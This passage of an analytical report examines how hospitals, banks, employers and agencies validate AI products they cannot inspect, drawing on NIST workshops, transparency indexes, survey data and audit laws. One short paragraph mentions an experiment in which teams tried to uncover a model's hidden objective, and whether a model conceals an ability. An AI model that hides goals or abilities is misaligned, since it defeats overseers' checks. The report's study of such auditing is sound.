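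A pilot at Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, shows some of what a buyer can learn from such records. Companies in six states use AI to screen requests for treatment that needs approval in advance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on health-care AI by Nonalgorithmic, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, which can be calculated without access to the model. The 22 were not necessarily mistakes, because a cautious system might refer any doubtful request to a person, and the figures do not measure how often the AI approved requests wrongly. The public has some of the pilot's records only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them.

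Deployers rarely get to inspect the model itself. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. The claim was originally about tests before release, and they extend it to monitoring. It is persuasive for some questions, such as whether a model is concealing an ability, but a hospital can rigorously count missed emergencies without that access. Training data can matter as much as the internals. In an experiment they describe, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

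### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues gathered complaints about access, along with many other comments, for NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than 10 federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme.

This is a good way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but it can't establish how common each one is. Deployers were also a minority at the largest workshop. Its 157 participants could choose more than one role, and about 84 described themselves as academic researchers, against about 42 who chose deployer or distribution platform. (Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216, although NIST gives the total as over 250.)

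One participant said "we just don't have visibility" into how outside companies' applications would use the organisation's data. Organisations also can't always see which AI tools their own staff use, because staff who have an approved tool may still put some questions to another one through a personal account. A hospital, for example, can't validate a chatbot if it doesn't know that staff are using it.

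Developers and deployers share information poorly. Participants wanted to know what a company should report to its supplier and what it should report to its customers. Some were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Developers don't know how people use their model unless a deployer tracks this and tells them. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which is a poor source for incidents such as a missed case of sepsis.

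Several participants mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring, and some said that organisations may avoid it for that reason. Human reviewers add to the cost. The correct answers needed to check a system often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Participants also complained repeatedly that it was hard to hire qualified people or train existing staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

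Participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, who should fix the problems it reveals, and how to reduce the burden on the end user. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions, which is reasonable in a document that mainly records experts' views. But without answers, the hospital has no official backing when it asks the software company to help count missed emergencies.

### What developers publish

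Developers could answer some of these questions simply by publishing more. In the latest edition of an index that scores how open they are, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed 13 companies, each on one major model. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. (Klyman also worked on the NIST report, so the two are not entirely independent.)

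xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, they share no information about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Without information about training data, the hospital can't judge whether its test cases are new to the model. Without a list of known risks, the software company has to guess what to test first. And if the developer doesn't describe its safeguards, nobody downstream can anticipate which patients' notes the model might refuse to process.

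In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell to other businesses earned on average around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing information such as how they built their models. This is possibly because business customers ask for such information, which would be encouraging for hospitals. But four companies are too few to be sure, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

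The index covers what companies disclose publicly, so it can miss documents they show customers in confidence. Seven companies submitted their own reports and the index's staff prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the scores are a better guide to companies' disclosure habits than to any model a hospital would buy today.

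### What a contract can allow or prevent

The hospital depends on its contract with the software company for most of the access in the table. Terms differ between suppliers, so the hospital has to read its own contract. Four kinds of clause affect validation most.

Clauses written for another purpose may restrict testing. A ban on automated use, for instance, could prevent the hospital from submitting 500 old cases overnight, and a ban on reverse engineering could make its lawyers nervous about tests that change one detail at a time. The hospital should ask for explicit permission to do both, and for a test copy of the product that accepts old records.

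A restriction on publication harms the hospital that signs it less than it harms everyone else, because the hospital can still act on its own results, while the next buyer has to discover the same fault again. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. People call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed Oracle. At a minimum, the hospital should keep the right to share results with regulators and other customers.

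A validation is useful only for as long as the supplier keeps the version that was tested. A silent run of 46 days, a month of reading records and two weeks of supervised shifts take about three months. If the supplier retires each version after six months, the hospital gets only three months of validated use before it has to repeat the process for the next version or accept a shorter check.

Notice of an update is much more useful if it comes with a copy of the new version to test. Without one, the hospital can't use 30 days' warning to measure what the update changes. The software company also can't safely promise more notice than the developer has promised it. If the developer gives 30 days' notice of a change to its model, the software company may be unable to honour a clause that offers the hospital 90.

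Suppliers have real reasons for limiting access. Rao and colleagues report that developers cite trade secrets when they withhold details of their models, and legal exposure when they withhold information about their data. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent it from sharing them. Security is also a concern, because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, and an old version that stays online may contain flaws that the new one was meant to remove.

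These reasons justify withholding some things but not others. The software company can plausibly claim that how it trains its model is a trade secret, but it has a much weaker claim to secrecy over the share of patients over 70 whom the assistant wrongly flags. One hospital shouldn't see another's raw logs, but it could see a table of error counts. The company could also keep an old version in an isolated test system that isn't used in patient care.

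### How banks validate models they can't open

Banks have for years bought credit-scoring and fraud-detection models that they can't fully inspect from outside companies. SR 11-7, guidance issued by US supervisors in 2011, advised banks to require evidence from the vendor about a model's design and testing. It advised banks that couldn't see the code to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the output changes, and on comparisons with other models.

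In April 2026 three agencies replaced that guidance with a shorter version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They acknowledge that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but say the same principles still apply. The bank, or an outsider it hires, should validate the product. The bank should also understand the model's design, development data and performance, check its outputs against what later happens, and justify any adjustments it makes for its own business. The new section on vendors is two paragraphs long and omits the earlier list of what a bank should demand from them.

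Comparing predictions with outcomes needs no inside access at all. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 3% of 2,000 borrowers will default, which would be 60 people, and 90 do. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 15 either way, so the model is probably too optimistic. In a recession defaults are not independent, and the bank would want to know whether a second model had made the same mistake. (Banks have their own version of the unflagged patient, since they seldom learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

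The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get something changed. A hospital could do part of this at little expense by having someone other than the manager who bought the assistant decide whether it works. It could also follow the usual order and validate the assistant before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

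Some banks may not do this, however. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A large bank therefore has official advice on validating a credit-scoring model that it can't inspect, but much less on validating an assistant built on a language model. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that in April the agencies were planning a request for information on AI models, including generative AI and agents. Meanwhile, a bank can still count an assistant's errors as it would a credit-scoring model's.

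### The label on hospital software

US health regulators instead made software companies supply the information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. National Law Review reported that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how the company validated it and how well it performs. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their leaders and software suppliers to show them the source attributes.

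Less than two years later, ONC decided to abolish the requirement. Its December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, along with the AI information, often called a model card. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026 and is much narrower, removing 14 criteria (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). But it still abolishes the model card requirement, which ends along with the risk-management duty on 28 December 2026.

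ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save \$1.55 billion, so the cards account for only part of that figure.

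Clinicians probably won't read 31 facts about an alert while caring for patients, but that doesn't justify the removal. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed it, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee such tools. The FDA won't fill the whole gap, because many of the decision tools inside health records fall outside its review of medical devices.

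A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its purchase agreement and again at every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small one will now have to negotiate for information that its supplier was previously required to give every customer, even though the supplier has probably already written it down.

### Documents, technical access and outside testers

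Better documents would help most with facts the supplier already knows, such as how it defined sepsis, which patients it tested the model on, when training ended and what it changed in the last update. It can share all of this without revealing the model's weights. If Epic's customers had known how Epic dated the onset of sepsis, a careful buyer might have doubted the accuracy figures before switching the model on. But Michigan could not have learned from any document how poorly the model would perform there.

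To measure performance and trace changes, the hospital needs modest technical access: a test copy, both the old and new versions side by side for a few months, and logs that identify which version gave each answer. The software company can provide these without exposing much that a competitor would want. The company needs similar terms from the developer, because otherwise it can't keep the model unchanged long enough for anyone to test it.

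An independent tester should search the training data for the hospital's test cases, because the hospital can't freely send patients' records to the developer and the developer won't open its data to thousands of customers. A tester whom both trust could run the search and report only the number of matches. The same tester could check whether the supplier's published figures are accurate. The hospital can't do this from its own patients alone, because a lower local score may only mean that its patients are harder to assess.

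Even with the weights, training data and logs, a tester may be unable to explain why the assistant missed a particular patient. The hospital can act without that explanation. If most of the missed patients are over 70, it can have a nurse recheck everyone in that age group whom the assistant didn't flag.

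## Whether deployers have the data, staff and money

A hospital can notice a pattern like that only if it has enough missed patients to count and can pay someone to read their records. The best evidence on whether deployers can do this comes from US hospitals, which since 2023 have answered national survey questions about testing their predictive models. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment.

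### What the surveys measured

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers from 2023 to an American Hospital Association survey. The association sends the survey to chief executives and asks for answers from whoever knows most about the hospital's health software. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy and 44% had checked for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that these checks used the hospitals' own data.

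The percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Bielick and colleagues, for example, mistakenly treat all 2,425 hospitals as users. The 61% applies only to the 65% of hospitals that used models, so about 40% of all hospitals used models and checked their accuracy, and about 25% used them without reporting a check.

The figures for 2024 were better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the same survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Among those users, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had checked them for bias, up from 44%. Including hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models raises the accuracy figure to 82%, but a hospital in that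 extra group might have checked its appointment model and not its sepsis model.

Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. That leaves only about 3% who said nobody had checked the accuracy of any model. Some of the "don't know" answers may come from hospitals where doctors ran a test and never told the IT department. That would still be a problem, because the IT department usually has to change the settings if a test goes badly. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of the survey, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals can't ask the developer how a model was tested if they don't know who built it.

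In 2024, 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't respond were more likely to be small and rural, and less likely to belong to a larger group. Researchers adjust for this by giving more weight to the small rural hospitals that did respond. But if small hospitals with an enthusiastic IT manager are more likely both to respond and to test their software, the adjustment doesn't correct for this, and the true testing rates are lower than the published ones.

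The surveys also don't measure the quality of evaluations. Hospitals report what share of their models have been evaluated on data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital that ran a six-week silent test and one that looked at 20 flags could give the same answer, and neither would have to say what it did with the result. A hospital that belongs to a group could also count a test done at another hospital in the group. That is weaker evidence of how a model performs locally, since Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, cite research in which sepsis models performed differently at different hospitals within one system. So the share of hospitals that do anything like the local validation described earlier is probably well below 71%.

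### Which hospitals test

Chang and colleagues break down the 2024 results by type of hospital. The last three columns show the share of users that did each kind of check for all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
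| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Size matters less than belonging to a hospital system. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, large ones are 9 percentage points more likely than small ones to check its accuracy, while system members are 35 points more likely than independent hospitals. This is probably because a small hospital in a system can borrow analysts from its parent or rely on the parent's test. Between the two surveys, the rate rose from 66% to 76% for system members and fell from 44% to 41% for independent hospitals, a drop small enough to be chance.

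These comparisons don't separate one characteristic from another. Hospitals in systems also tend to be larger, and hospitals that use Epic's records are much more likely to check accuracy than those that use other suppliers' (80% against 52%). The survey didn't ask hospitals why they hadn't tested, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from lack of money. Nong's team noted that some hospitals might skip a thorough evaluation because of its cost, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The 2023 results fit that explanation, since hospitals with higher profit margins reported more local testing. Hospitals that built their own models also reported more, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare.

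### Language models arrived before the testing data

In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used a language model inside their electronic records, and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They found that the early adopters were mostly not the hospitals with the most experience of testing. They counted three practices: checking most or all predictive models for accuracy, checking them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. Among hospitals that had a language model or planned to get one soon, those with all three practices were about 12 percentage points less likely to have one already than those with only one.

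Careful hospitals may have waited for better evidence, but hospitals with none of the practices were also less likely to be early adopters. A hospital's records supplier seems to have mattered more. Hospitals that used that supplier's predictive models were 22 percentage points more likely to have a language model already, presumably because the supplier offered one that was easy to switch on. About a third of hospitals that used any predictive models had none of the three practices in place for most of those models.

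In the newest survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Reported use of generative AI rose partly because the survey question now includes tools outside the electronic record, but use under the old definition still almost doubled, from 31.5% to 61%. The most common application was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, used by 73% of hospitals.

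Richwine and colleagues give no figures on testing, so the latest national testing rates cover only predictive models and date from before most hospitals had a language model. Hospitals that used AI reported, on average, more than nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey. If each use needed the three months that a full validation of the triage assistant would take, one team validating them one at a time would need more than two years. Scheduling software needs far less scrutiny than a triage tool, but someone still has to decide which tools need only a short check.

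### A hospital with 30 cases a year

Some hospitals couldn't validate a product properly even with unlimited money, because they see too few cases. Suppose a small hospital's sepsis model would score 1,500 admissions a year, and 2% of those patients, or 30 a year, have sepsis. Estimating the model's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 139 cases, so the hospital would have to collect data for more than four and a half years. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times.

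Even if the hospital hired an excellent analyst, the analyst would have only 30 cases to study. If the product can run on old records, the analyst could review five years of patients in a few weeks. But the oldest records may predate a change in how the hospital treats sepsis or stores its data.

One year of cases is still useful. If the model catches 27 of the 30, its measured sensitivity is 90%. A model that really catches 60% would almost never reach 27, so the hospital can rule out a terrible product. The product could still be mediocre, because a model that really catches 80% would do at least this well about one time in eight. There might be only six cases among people over 70, which is too few to produce separate figures for older patients.

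The hospital has much better data on false alarms than on missed cases. It sees 1,470 patients a year without sepsis, which is enough to measure a specificity of about 90% to within 1.5 percentage points. After a year it would have a fairly accurate estimate of how much extra work the model creates, but only a rough one of how many emergencies it misses. There is some risk that managers will judge the product by its false alarm rate because they can measure it well.

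These hospitals can get little help from published research. Brown and Davis searched for studies of AI in rural US health care from 2010 to April 2025 and found 26, 14 on predictive models and 12 on data or research systems. Half mentioned a lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation, and none involved training, testing or using generative AI in a rural setting. Rural hospitals may test products without publishing the results, but other hospitals don't benefit from those tests.

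### New York City's hiring audits

Outside medicine, the closest thing to a natural experiment is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is about 0.67. Calculating this takes much less work than validating a triage assistant. Like the annual review in Colorado's 2024 Act, the audit doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Because the law requiring the audit leaves out age, it also wouldn't reveal a tool that marks down older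 nurses.

Few employers seem to publish even this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. More than a year after enforcement began, Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every published audit and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so we can't conclude that about 95% of them broke it. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that their tool was outside the law, a judgement that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as entirely up to the employer. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can avoid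 the law by leaving that role to a manager. The 18 audits would mean that 15% of covered employers complied if the law covered 30% of the 391 (about 117), but that nearly all complied if it covered 5% (about 20). *Null Compliance* takes its title from the researchers' name for this situation, in which a missing audit can't show whether an employer broke the law.

The city agency that enforces the law has the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller,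 reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), added that the agency had particular trouble where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

Enforcement may get stricter. The agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, although much of the agency's recent work has concerned prices and subscriptions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

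None of this shows whether employers *could* test. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties of auditing these systems for bias. They work for a company that sells auditing software, which gives them both first-hand experience of the problems and a commercial interest. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that doesn't test lacks the data or would rather not know the results.

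### Public agencies

The comptroller also audited how four New York State agencies used AI from January 2019 to November 2024, Government Technology reported: those responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. None had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* by BABL AI, which sells such audits. The agency for older people wasn't sure whether its AI companion device counted as AI under the state's policy. The motor vehicles department had written its own rules and then exempted its facial recognition system from them.

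In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported similar findings from a follow-up audit of New York City's agencies. The agencies report their own use of AI, and their risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

These organisations are far bigger than a rural hospital, which suggests that size doesn't guarantee testing when nobody requires it. But four state agencies and one city are a small sample. There is even less evidence on small private firms, and there seems to be no survey of them comparable to the hospital survey.

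### Six ways to help

People who want deployers to test AI systems have suggested several ways to help those that lack the data, staff or money. The proposals differ in who pays and in how much work they leave to the deployer.

| Remedy | Who pays | What remains local | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling data | The members, or a grant | Comparing local results with the pool's | Members may hold back embarrassing results |
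| Shared testing service | Subscribers or suppliers | Thresholds, data feeds, trials with staff | A service that suppliers pay may go easy on them |
| Tests run by the supplier | The supplier, then customers through the price | Defining success, marking the cases | The supplier judges its own product |
| Guidance and certification | The hospital | All the testing | Suppliers help write the guidance, and the certifier earns fees from hospitals |
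| Public funding | Taxpayers | Most of the testing | An agency that promotes AI may prefer to fund purchases |
| Exemption | Patients or applicants, who suffer the errors | Whatever the deployer chooses to do | The deployer has a reason not to look |

Pooling is the only one of the six that directly solves the problem of having only 30 cases. Five small hospitals that use the same version of a model and define sepsis in the same way would together have 150 cases after a year. They could share tables of counts without sharing their patients' records.

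However, a pooled figure can hide a bad result at one hospital. Suppose the model catches 27 of 30 cases at each of four hospitals and 15 of 30 at the fifth. The pooled sensitivity is 82%, although it is 90% at the first four and 50% at the fifth. The fifth hospital needs its own count to find the problem, but the gap is large enough to detect even in a small sample. With pooling, the group would therefore measure how well the product usually works, and each small hospital would only have to check whether it is an exception.

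New York City's rules similarly let several employers rely on one audit of pooled data. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data first, so it can't rely entirely on data about other employers' applicants.

### Borrowing someone else's testers

A shared testing service would also supply the staff. Hospital systems already work somewhat like this, and the 35-point gap between their members and independent hospitals is the closest available evidence on the effects of shared testing. However, the gap shows only that more of the members' models get some kind of check. It does not measure whether patients are better off.

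Independent hospitals could save money by sharing the work they have in common. As an invented example, suppose 20 of them use the same triage assistant and would each spend \$30,000 on a local review, or \$600,000 in total. A shared service might spend \$150,000 on software, a marking scheme and tests of each new version, plus \$10,000 at each hospital, for a total of \$350,000. The hospitals would still have to choose their own thresholds and watch how their nurses respond to the assistant.

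If suppliers choose and pay the testing service, they can switch to a more lenient one. If hospitals pay, the tester has less reason to please suppliers, but the smallest hospitals may not be able to afford the subscription. As a compromise, suppliers could pay into a common fund while hospitals choose the tester.

The supplier could also run the local test itself. This may be the only option for a hospital with no analysts, and Everson and colleagues argue that hospitals' reliance on the companies that supply their record systems makes it more important for those companies to ensure that their AI works. But even an honest test can define success in a way that makes the model look better than it is, as with Epic's first sepsis model. A small hospital can protect itself fairly cheaply by having its own doctors mark the cases and by writing the pass mark into the contract.

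### Guidance and certification

The largest professional effort is a partnership between the Joint Commission, which sets standards for US health care organisations and accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that clinicians founded. Its members include technology companies and start-ups. When the partnership was announced, the Joint Commission (2025) said it would bring AI guidance to more than 80% of US health care organisations. The partners' first guidance, released in September 2025, recommended local validation and monitoring (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). The guidance isn't binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

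In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly (MedWrench, *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*, 2026). The certificate covers an organisation's policies, safeguards, monitoring and staff training. Tonoc Bonilla (2026), a health care lawyer, explains that it doesn't validate any particular AI product. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate and still use a sepsis model that misses most cases, although the hospital's monitoring should eventually reveal this.

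In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large health system in New Jersey, became the first organisation to earn the certificate. Starting with a large system is reasonable, but organisations of this kind were already the most likely to test. The scheme has no published results yet on whether certified hospitals catch more faulty products or treat patients better. For a hospital with no analysts, guidance mainly clarifies what work is needed, but the hospital still can't do it.

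### Public money and exemptions

Nong's team recommended financial incentives and technical support for hospitals that struggle to test, along with stronger regulation. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build their capacity for AI. Whether that leads to more testing depends on how hospitals spend the money, since a hospital could use an AI grant to buy new products and still have nobody to check them. A funder could avoid this by reserving part of each grant for validation and by paying for staff shared across a region, since one rural hospital may not have enough work for a full-time analyst.

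*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies and names differences in hospitals' capacity to govern AI as one of four main gaps in US regulation. It calls for governance structures that scale with the hospital. The simplest way to scale a duty is to exempt small organisations from it, as Colorado's 2024 Act would have done for many employers with fewer than 50 staff. An exemption saves money for the organisations that can least afford to test, but a patient at a small hospital is no less likely to be harmed if an AI tool misses their sepsis.

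A narrower exemption would excuse small deployers only from what they can't do. A hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year can't estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, and a law requiring it to would lead it to report a falsely precise figure or pay a consultant. The hospital can still check that its laboratory results reach the model on time, and count the model's flags. A doctor can also read the record of every patient with sepsis, about one every 12 days, and look at what the model did, which would be much more work at a large hospital.
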